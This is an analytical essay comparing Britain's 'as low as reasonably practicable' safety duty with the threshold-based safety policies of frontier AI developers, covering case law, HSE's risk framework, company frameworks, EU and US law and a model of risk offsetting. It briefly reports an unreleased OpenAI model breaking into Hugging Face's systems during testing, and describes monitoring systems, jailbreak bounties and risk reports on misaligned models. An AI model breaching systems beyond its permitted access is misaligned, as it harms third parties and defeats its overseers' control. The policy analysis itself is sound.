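# As-Low-As-Reasonably-Practicable Duties as an Alternative to Threshold Compliance in AI Safety

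## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" require?

"As low as reasonably practicable", usually shortened to ALARP, is a standard in British safety law. Anyone who creates a risk through work must keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. The standard applies to factories, railways, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Most developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have instead written safety policies that set a threshold and commit them to staying below it. Whether the British duty would work better for AI depends on what it requires, which lawyers usually explain by starting with a mining case from 1949.

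### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from the side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, and the National Coal Board, which ran the mine, had not supported it with timber or lining. The wall contained a fossilised tree that formed a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the material beside it. Edwards's widow sued the Board.

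The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The duty was absolute as worded, but the Act also provided a defence. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice charity, explains that an owner who breached the duty could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. The Board argued that if the road in this case needed support, so did every road in every mine, at an impossible cost. The Court of Appeal rejected that premise because only some roads needed support, and the Board had never worked out which.

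In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that the phrase implies a calculation in which the owner weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice that the preventive measures would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeds if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk trivial compared with the sacrifice.

The duty therefore doesn't require everything that is physically possible. But it requires much more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would, because the owner must still adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth. Regulators have tried to quantify "somewhat". Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident. An owner who never made it, like the Board, will struggle to prove afterwards that it would have justified leaving the measure out.

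### From mines to every workplace

In the early 1970s the government asked Lord Robens to review how Britain regulated risks at work. His committee concluded that continually adding regulations and inspectors could not make workplaces safe. It argued that the people who create the risks and those who work with them should bear primary responsibility, and that the law should state general duties and leave detailed standards to regulations.

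Parliament followed this in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2(1) requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable", and breach is a crime. The Act also protects members of the public whom the employer's business puts at risk. The duty holder is the person or company that creates the risk and owes the duty, which can be an employer, designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier. The general duty sets the result that the duty holder must achieve and lets the duty holder choose how to achieve it.

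The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces the Act, set out its reading of the duty in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Whether a duty holder can afford a measure is irrelevant, so a struggling firm owes the same precautions as a rich one. The duty holder must weigh only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and under its control. A railway company need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers onto more dangerous roads, since it cannot control how people choose to travel. As an exception to the foreseeability rule, HSE may also expect a duty holder to consider very unlikely events if the consequences would be extreme, such as a severe earthquake at a major chemical site.

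The usual statutory phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable", which describes how much the duty holder must do. Engineers and regulators more often use ALARP, which describes how low the risk should be once the duty holder has done it. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, HSE wrote that the two "call for the same set of tests". Some Australian practitioners disagree and treat them as separate legal tests. ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the radiation-protection version. It applies below the legal dose limits, where its effect on workers' doses can be measured. HSE interprets all three phrases as including the gross disproportion test, but other countries that have borrowed the wording do not always do so.

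The European Commission thought the British wording excused employers too easily. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", though it let member states make an exception for unforeseeable or exceptional events. Its preamble stated that safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". The British government replied that its law makes employers automatically criminally liable and allows one narrow defence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's action in *Case C-127/05* (2007).

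The judges held that the directive does not demand liability without fault. They also held that the Commission had not shown that the British phrase narrowed the duty, because it had not explained clearly enough what else the duty contained. The Commission therefore failed to prove its case, but the court did not endorse the phrase. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007), a report from a trade-union research body, nevertheless described the ruling as accepting that financial considerations can limit the duty. Stewart (2007), writing for Scottish lawyers in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "more than usually Delphic obscurity".

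The two sides disagreed less about prevention than one would expect from the litigation. The Commission conceded that no employer has to provide a workplace with zero risk, and that an employer might properly judge some risks too small to need any measures. They disagreed mainly about residual risk, the risk that remains after the employer has put its measures in place. The Commission wanted the employer to be responsible for accidents resulting from that risk, whether or not it was at fault. Under the British duty, an employer who has done everything reasonably practicable has committed no offence, and the people exposed bear the remaining risk.

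### The tolerability of risk framework

Asquith's test weighs the cost of a safety measure against the risk, so even a very large risk could pass if every available measure were ruinously expensive. British regulators closed this gap by setting an upper limit on risk, which they first worked out in public for nuclear power.

The inquiry into a proposed pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, in Suffolk, ran from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1991). Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power stations. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. Until then, regulators and industry had mostly treated the size of such risks as a matter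 for experts.

HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point. HSE chose the word "tolerable" deliberately, to distinguish it from "acceptable". Accepting a risk means being prepared to take it more or less as it is, whereas tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it properly and will reduce it further if and when they can.

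HSE built the tolerability of risk framework from this, sorting risks into three regions. In 2001 it extended the framework from nuclear power to everything it regulated. The figures below are one person's chance of death in a year.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must stop unless the duty holder can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
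| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may continue, provided the duty holder has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Regulators do not normally press for more, though whether the legal duty itself ends here is disputed |

HSE based these numbers on risks that people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE judged that a member of the public should bear no more than a tenth of that from any single large plant, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the chance of electrocution at home. These comparisons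 show what people put up with, but they don't prove that the levels are right. Applying the levels also requires estimating a risk well enough to compare it with traffic and household wiring.

Michael Barnes, who conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling for all industries but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because a new station could broadly achieve it. Accidents that kill many people at once needed a separate criterion, since a risk that is small for each neighbour can still be catastrophic for the town. In 2001 HSE proposed that the risk from a single major industrial site should be considered intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

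The framework combines a limit with a balancing test because HSE considered simpler rules in 2001 and found each inadequate on its own. A universal limit on individual risk protects everyone equally, but it can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Pure cost-benefit comparison sets no upper limit on risk. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. The framework therefore relies mainly on the equal limit for the highest risks and on comparing costs and benefits for lower ones, and it draws on technical standards throughout.

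Tolerability of risk is still central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). But Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, urged the government to take over the job of defining what is tolerable, so that regulators apply ALARP more proportionately.

### The duty below the limit

HSE wrote in 2001 that the framework's limits "rarely bite" in practice. The death rate in construction in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers, and in services it was about 1 in 390,000. These averages hide the higher risks in more exposed trades such as roofing, which HSE had put much closer to the limit. Still, if the law had required employers only to meet the limit, most in Britain would have had nothing left to do.

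Operators who meet the limit still have a duty to reduce risk further. For radiation, asbestos and similar hazards, HSE described first a level of exposure that nobody may exceed, then a legal duty on each employer to improve on it and "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable". Suppose a plant exposes its nearest neighbour to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death each year, a fifth of the limit for the public. The operator must still find out what further measures exist and adopt every one whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

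Under the hazardous substances rules as they stood in 2001, British regulators considered a fixed exposure limit sufficient for some chemicals but required employers to keep reducing exposure to others. For a chemical with a known safe threshold, HSE could set a standard at which it expected minimal risk to health, provided that good practice could meet it. For a chemical with serious effects and no identifiable safe level, HSE set a maximum, and employers had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

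Most duty holders never do Asquith's calculation from first principles. HSE begins with relevant good practice, the established measures that a regulator accepts as the starting point for meeting the duty in a given situation, and expects at least those measures whatever the estimated risk. In HSE's experience, they are usually enough. Good practice goes out of date as knowledge and techniques change, so duty holders must review their risks periodically.

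In the most hazardous industries the duty holder must also produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator of a nuclear station must satisfy the inspectors with a safety case before construction can begin, and needs further consents at important steps after that. Under the arrangements HSE described in 1992, an operator who wanted to run a reactor beyond its agreed period had to compare it with modern standards. Where the old design fell short, the operator had to justify continuing and make whatever improvements were reasonably practicable for the years it still hoped to run. HSE expected that every plant would eventually reach a point where the operator either had to close it or preferred closing it to paying for further improvements.

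HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites reduced the exercise to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE thought operators would find nothing more to do, short of shutting the plant, in only a minority of cases. Operators had to adopt any measure that looked reasonable on engineering grounds unless they could show that its cost was grossly disproportionate.

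Under threshold compliance, a company has met its obligation once its risk, or some stand-in for risk such as a model's capability, is below a set line, even if it could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. ALARP requires the company to establish whether it can reasonably do anything more.

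## How are AI developers' safety duties set today?

Frontier AI developers wrote most of their current safety duties themselves, in frontier safety policies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they aim to keep the risks of advanced models "at an acceptable level". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these policies.

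### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to meet that description and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

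A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its provider. A developer can calculate this amount for its own model before anyone has tested it, but two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do. Legislators mostly use compute to decide which companies the rules cover, and leave how safe those companies must be to other provisions.

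A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, such as HSE's ceiling of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no comparable figure in their policies.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI developers should use risk thresholds. Its example is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper considers such a rule more principled than a capability threshold because it limits risk directly, while capability is only a proxy for risk. The same hacking skill is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a company monitors closely, and a capability threshold alone does not account for that difference.

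Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A company that had to keep its estimate below a number might simply produce a low estimate. As a compromise, they recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct part if the estimates improve.

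This would give the thresholds a better basis and perhaps put them in better places. It wouldn't by itself change what a developer has to do once it is below them.

### How a company framework works

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines a "Critical Capability Level" for each, the minimum capability a model would need to do so. Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to each level. They try to give the model suitable tools and computing power because its future users will have them too. The company also sets alert thresholds, intended to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

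If a model reaches a critical level, its developer adds safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring, account restrictions and payments to outsiders who find ways round the protections. The developer tests these safeguards and writes a safety case. It can then release the model only if an internal governance body decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind deems the risk from a model that reaches none of the levels acceptable for further development and deployment, because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level, and its wider policies may require more. In April 2026 it also added "Tracked Capability Levels", lower thresholds that trigger lighter precautions in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed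 the lower thresholds but criticised the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment. These thresholds bring more models into the process, but they still don't oblige the company to look for further improvements to a model that falls below them.

Google DeepMind does consider cost when it decides what each level of its framework should require. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends security somewhat above the second level on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. It thinks higher security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation, partly because defenders could use AI too. For models that could fully automate the work of its own AI researchers, it recommends level four on the RAND scale, even if the cost is substantial. These are the kind of judgments required under ALARP, but ALARP weights them in favour of safety, whereas Google DeepMind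 asks only that precautions be "proportionate" to a model's expected impact.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows a similar sequence. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A model with High capability in biology or chemistry, for instance, needs tighter security and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

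In 2026, after evaluating the model that became Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated all its earlier models High at most. Meanwhile, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after these two events. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold when it classified Astra.

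The new safeguard that required the most computation was a monitoring system that checks every token, or fragment of text, a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It uses about 20% extra computation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI made it compulsory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for any model at least as capable as its earlier model, Sol. The system had not been running on the model that broke out because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what that model could do.

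Under a continuing duty, OpenAI would have had to ask earlier whether using a fifth more computation for monitoring was grossly disproportionate to the risk of leaving a capable model unmonitored. It might still have got the answer wrong, since a company that underestimates its model will also underestimate the benefit of monitoring it. But it would have needed a reason to leave monitoring out, and the new rule suggests that the extra computation was manageable. The rule also covers models in Sol's class, which OpenAI had rated below Critical, so the safeguard now applies below the company's highest risk threshold.

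### Anthropic's move away from fixed safeguards

Anthropic began with the strictest version of the threshold approach. Its 2023 policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that structure in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps a table of capability thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't promise that Anthropic will meet the industry-wide standard if other developers don't. OpenAI has kept similar flexibility. Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

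Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the risk left after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The argument is close in form to a safety case. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and a separate trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if it rests heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models.

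Anthropic has, in some areas, committed itself to something like continuous improvement. It maintains a public list of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it states that the goals are "not hard commitments". It has also sometimes done more than its thresholds required. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway because it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

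Anthropic's "General upleveling" clause comes nearest to ALARP. When Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor is using a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it promises "a significant effort" to match or beat that safeguard. The clause doesn't depend on any capability threshold, so it can require Anthropic to do more even with a model that has crossed none. It resembles the British expectation that duty holders keep up with relevant good practice.

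The clause is a good deal weaker than the British test, though. It applies only once a competitor has adopted a safeguard, however cheap that safeguard is. It compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's, while the British test would compare Anthropic's cost with the risk removed. Anthropic also says it won't necessarily delay development or deployment while it catches up. The policy is voluntary, so the company can amend or delete the clause.

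### What Europe requires

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for providers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers, so the company has to define the next tier before its model gets there. It must then explain and justify how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For some less central risks, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers don't suit.

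The company must also leave a safety margin in case tests missed some of what the model can do, the model improves after the assessment, or someone bypasses the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, signatories go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they have found the risks acceptable.

The Code requires a safety margin whose size depends on the company's uncertainty, not on the cost of further safeguards. A signatory that has properly shown its risks to be acceptable, with that margin included, doesn't have to adopt another safeguard just because it is cheap. The Code does expect companies to keep assessing and mitigating risk throughout a model's life, but the aim is to keep the risk acceptable. Each company makes the initial proposal for what counts as "acceptable".

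The AI Act contains stronger language, though mostly for other products. Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Providers must manage risk continuously and bring the remaining risk down to a level "judged to be acceptable". They must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this design requirement obliges a provider to do more even when the remaining risk is already acceptable, and it does not mention cost. Other parts of the article soften the requirement by covering only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and by allowing the provider to seek "an appropriate balance" among its risk management measures.

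The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had gone further and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticized this wording in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). A provider can nearly always make a system a little safer by spending more on it or making it less useful, so a provider who took the wording literally could never finish. In practice someone would have to decide when to stop, and the wording gave no principle for deciding. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this would produce neither a proportionate burden nor systems that people had reason to trust.

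They preferred the test of reasonableness in the European Parliament's draft. A provider would weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it and the benefits that might be lost, much as a British employer does under ALARP. They drew on negligence law and the EU's rules for medical devices. Those rules also use the phrase "as far as possible", but define it as reducing risk without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and risks.

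A reasonableness test also has a drawback, because it lets a provider weigh money against other people's safety or fundamental rights. The Commission had objected to the British duty on similar grounds in the European Court of Justice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accepted that such judgments involve values as well as engineering, so they wanted regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in the decisions, and the people affected to have a real say. Their argument is strongest against the literal wording of the draft. It is less clear that the argument defeats a rule of technical feasibility applied with some common sense, which is roughly what the legislators adopted.

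Article 9 governs only high-risk systems, including those that other companies build on frontier models, and not frontier models as such. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55, which requires them to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't specify how far they must reduce them. One could read this as a continuing duty, but companies that follow the Code will in practice stop at the level of risk they have justified as acceptable.

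### Reasonable care in American law

American developers have always been under a duty of this general kind. Anyone whose carelessness injures another person may have to pay damages in negligence, and the usual standard is reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed that standard as a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Asquith described his own calculation in *Edwards* two years later.

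The two tests give different results when a precaution costs slightly more than its expected benefit. Suppose a monitoring system costs $12 million and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, for an expected saving of $10 million. Hand's formula would let the developer leave the system out, but the British duty would require it, because a cost one-fifth above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. American courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and juries often just decide what a reasonable person would have done, but the American standard doesn't require a precaution's cost to be grossly disproportionate before a developer may leave it out.

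Reasonable care can require a developer to do more even when it is below the risk threshold it set for itself, because a court need not accept that threshold. Showing that competitors were equally lax is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few other owners supplied radios, but Hand observed that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. Anthropic's upleveling clause applies only after a competitor acts, so it would not require a precaution that the whole industry had neglected.

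The weakness of negligence law is that it normally gives someone a claim only after they have suffered harm, and they must show that the missing precaution would have prevented it. A developer may also argue that it isn't responsible for what a stranger chose to do with its model. The prospect of being sued gives companies a reason to take precautions, but no one is entitled to ask them beforehand what else they could do.

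California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

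Those larger companies must write and publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and decides whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. It must also describe how the company takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice. SB 53 thus makes a company's published promises legally binding but leaves their content largely to the company. A developer that keeps to its own thresholds has no further duty under the statute to reduce risk.

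As a result, an ambitious promise now carries more legal risk than a modest one. Anthropic and OpenAI both address legal requirements in documents separate from their main policies. OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code, and noted that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents may just be tidier, but they could also leave a company's more demanding commitments outside what a court would enforce.

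New York came closer to setting a substantive limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have barred the worst cases without requiring developers to keep reducing risk in the others. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's model, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers in New York to publish a framework and comply with it. It doesn't require a developer whose risk is already below its own thresholds to reduce that risk further.

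## Does a new safeguard lower risk, or free room for more of it?

A developer that has met its threshold is free to keep the extra safety from a better safeguard or to use the safeguard to justify a riskier product. The case for ALARP depends a good deal on which choice developers tend to make. If they nearly always kept the extra safety, a threshold would protect the public about as well as ALARP would.

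### A small model of risk under a limit

Suppose risk equals hazard multiplied by the fraction of it that safeguards don't stop. The hazard is the harm one would expect from an AI model in a year if it had no safeguards, and it grows with what the model can do and how many people can use it. A developer has a model with a hazard of 20 and one safeguard, perhaps a filter, that stops half of the harm. The risk is therefore 10, which is exactly the limit.

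Engineers then build a second safeguard, which stops half of what gets past the first. Together they let through a quarter of the hazard, so the risk falls to 5. The developer now has 5 units of headroom, the gap between the actual risk and the maximum allowed. It can use this up by dropping the first safeguard, by letting twice as many people use the model, or by releasing a model that is twice as hazardous.

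| Developer's position | Hazard | Fraction missed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard only | 20 | 1/2 | 10 |
| Both safeguards | 20 | 1/4 | 5 |
| Second safeguard only | 20 | 1/2 | 10 |
| Both safeguards, twice the users or twice the capability for harm | 40 | 1/4 | 10 |

In the last two rows, the developer still complies with the threshold, but the offsetting is full: the public is no safer than before the second safeguard existed. If the developer had raised the hazard only to 28, the risk would have risen to 7, and the offsetting would have been partial. In general, the largest hazard a developer may create is the limit divided by the fraction its safeguards miss, so halving that fraction doubles the hazard the threshold allows.

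Offsetting isn't always bad. Twice as many people may get a useful product, and a regulator who chose 10 as an acceptable risk has no obvious reason to object when the risk returns to 10. The developer also has a reason to invent the second safeguard, because it could then release something bigger. Koessler and colleagues list this continuing incentive to innovate as an advantage of risk thresholds. A developer under ALARP keeps some of the incentive, since the British framework also has an upper limit, but it knows that it may have to use any safeguard it invents.

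HSE would still object, because it expects companies to keep reducing a risk that is merely tolerable. The developer also has a practical reason to leave headroom unused, because it may have estimated the risk wrongly. If the two safeguards catch the same attacks, the second adds nothing. A developer that left the hazard at 20 then has a risk of 10 instead of the 5 it estimated, which is still within the limit. A developer that doubled the hazard to 40 believes its risk is 10, but the actual risk is 20, twice the limit.

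### Signs of offsetting in AI

OpenAI has cited better safeguards as a reason to relax restrictions. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would become less restrictive, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He said the company had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health, but could now safely relax most of these restrictions because it had new tools. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its changes had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

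If that figure held for every kind of sensitive conversation, such conversations could become roughly three to five times as common before the number of bad responses returned to its old level. Altman's argument for the change was reasonable, since the old restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no mental health problems. But a developer replacing its first safeguard with its second would be expected to argue this.

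Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 is closer to the case of wider access. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to a limited group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months before the public release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

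Anthropic said its safeguards had become "robust enough for a general release". It had built classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a bounty for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the protections. They found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also said it had deliberately set the filters too broadly and hoped to narrow them.

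Total risk may still be lower than it was in April. The classifiers may have prevented more misuse than the wider release added, and many of the new users will be defending systems. But Anthropic used a better safeguard to justify more exposure, and it plans to use further improvements partly to block fewer requests.

We would expect the same from companies that were trying to be careful, if Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are right about their incentives. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they study when two profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm in their model chooses how fast to develop its technology, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations. If the more advanced firm goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

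Fudenberg and Koh call the restrained outcome "pacing". When the firms are level with each other and below the threshold, they develop at full speed until they reach it. After that, they advance capability only as fast as safety improves. They never choose to stay well below the threshold. But the model assumes that there is no risk below the threshold, so the firms lose nothing by developing right up to it. If some risk remained below the threshold, the same behaviour would keep that risk higher than necessary.

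*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophical paper, takes the worry further. It argues that an AI safety measure can do harm if it postpones the first failure until the system is more powerful. Chalk similarly improves a climber's grip but also helps her climb higher, where a fall does more damage. In the small model, the hazard would grow by more than the safeguards offset, and the risk would end up above 10. The conclusion follows only if the measure does postpone a failure to a more dangerous moment, since a climber who uses chalk but stays at the same height is safer.

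### The same safeguard under ALARP

HSE tells its inspectors that when they weigh a safety measure against its cost, "the starting point should be the present situation". With both safeguards running, the present risk is 5, and the developer has to look for ways to reduce it further. A third safeguard that stopped half of the remaining risk would remove another 2.5 units, and the developer would have to adopt it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. If the developer wanted to use the 5 units of headroom to drop the first safeguard, it would have to justify raising the risk from 5 to 10 on grounds other than that 10 is within the limit.

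A bigger hazard is a harder case. Whether the duty could restrain the decision to build a more capable model is a separate question, but it does require more of the developer after that decision. If the hazard doubles to 40, the two safeguards leave a risk of 10, and the third would now remove 5 units instead of 2.5. The third safeguard, previously too expensive, may therefore become compulsory. Adopting it would bring the risk back down to 5, whereas a developer under a threshold could stop at 10.

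But ALARP doesn't prevent all offsetting, because a new safeguard also changes the value of the old one. Suppose preventing each unit of risk is worth £1 million a year. Before the second safeguard, the first reduced the risk from 20 units to 10, a benefit of £10 million a year. Regulators favour safety by multiplying the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. With a factor of 10, the developer would have had to spend up to £100 million a year on the first safeguard.

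With the second safeguard in place, removing the first would raise the risk only from 5 to 10, so the first now prevents 5 units. The factor may fall as well, because HSE gives safety more weight when the risk is high. Its guidance for inspectors of major hazard sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, uses a factor of at least 10 at the boundary of unacceptable risk and at least 1 or 2 where the risk is close to broadly acceptable. If the factor in the example falls to 5, the first safeguard justifies spending only £25 million, a quarter of the earlier figure. A safeguard costing £40 million a year would therefore no longer be compulsory, as it was before the second was added.

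Even with a fixed factor of 10, the justified spending would have halved to £50 million, because the second safeguard removes some of the risk that the first one would have removed. The falling factor halves it again, to £25 million. But the result depends on when the factor is measured. If the developer dropped its £40 million safeguard, the risk and the factor would both return to 10. Spending up to £50 million to restore the safeguard would then be justified, so the developer would have to put it back.

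HSE avoids this loop by allowing a company to relax its controls only if the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable afterwards. Applied consistently, that condition would let the developer drop the first safeguard only if it cost more than £50 million. This still weakens the duty, which had previously required spending of up to £100 million, but by less than the first calculation suggested.

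In practice, a developer might weaken a safeguard rather than remove it. Suppose the first safeguard costs £20 million a year, and a lighter version that stops 30% of the hazard costs £4 million. Before the second safeguard existed, the full version left a risk of 10 and the lighter one would have left 14. At a factor of 10, the 4-unit difference justified spending up to £40 million, so the developer had to pay the extra £16 million for the full version.

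With the second safeguard running, the full version leaves 5 units of risk and the lighter one leaves 7. At a factor of 5, those 2 units justify spending only £10 million. Even if the factor rises to 7 along with the risk, they justify £14 million, still less than the £16 million saved. A pure cost test therefore lets the developer switch to the lighter version, but not abandon the safeguard altogether, because the lighter version still removes 3 units for £4 million. The risk settles at 7, and the public keeps 3 of the 5 units it gained from the second safeguard.

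HSE does not rely solely on comparing costs with benefits, and it treats relaxing existing controls as exceptional. A country that adopted the cost comparison for AI without those further rules would lose some of the safety gained from a new safeguard, because existing controls could be relaxed in response.

### How close to the limit do firms operate?

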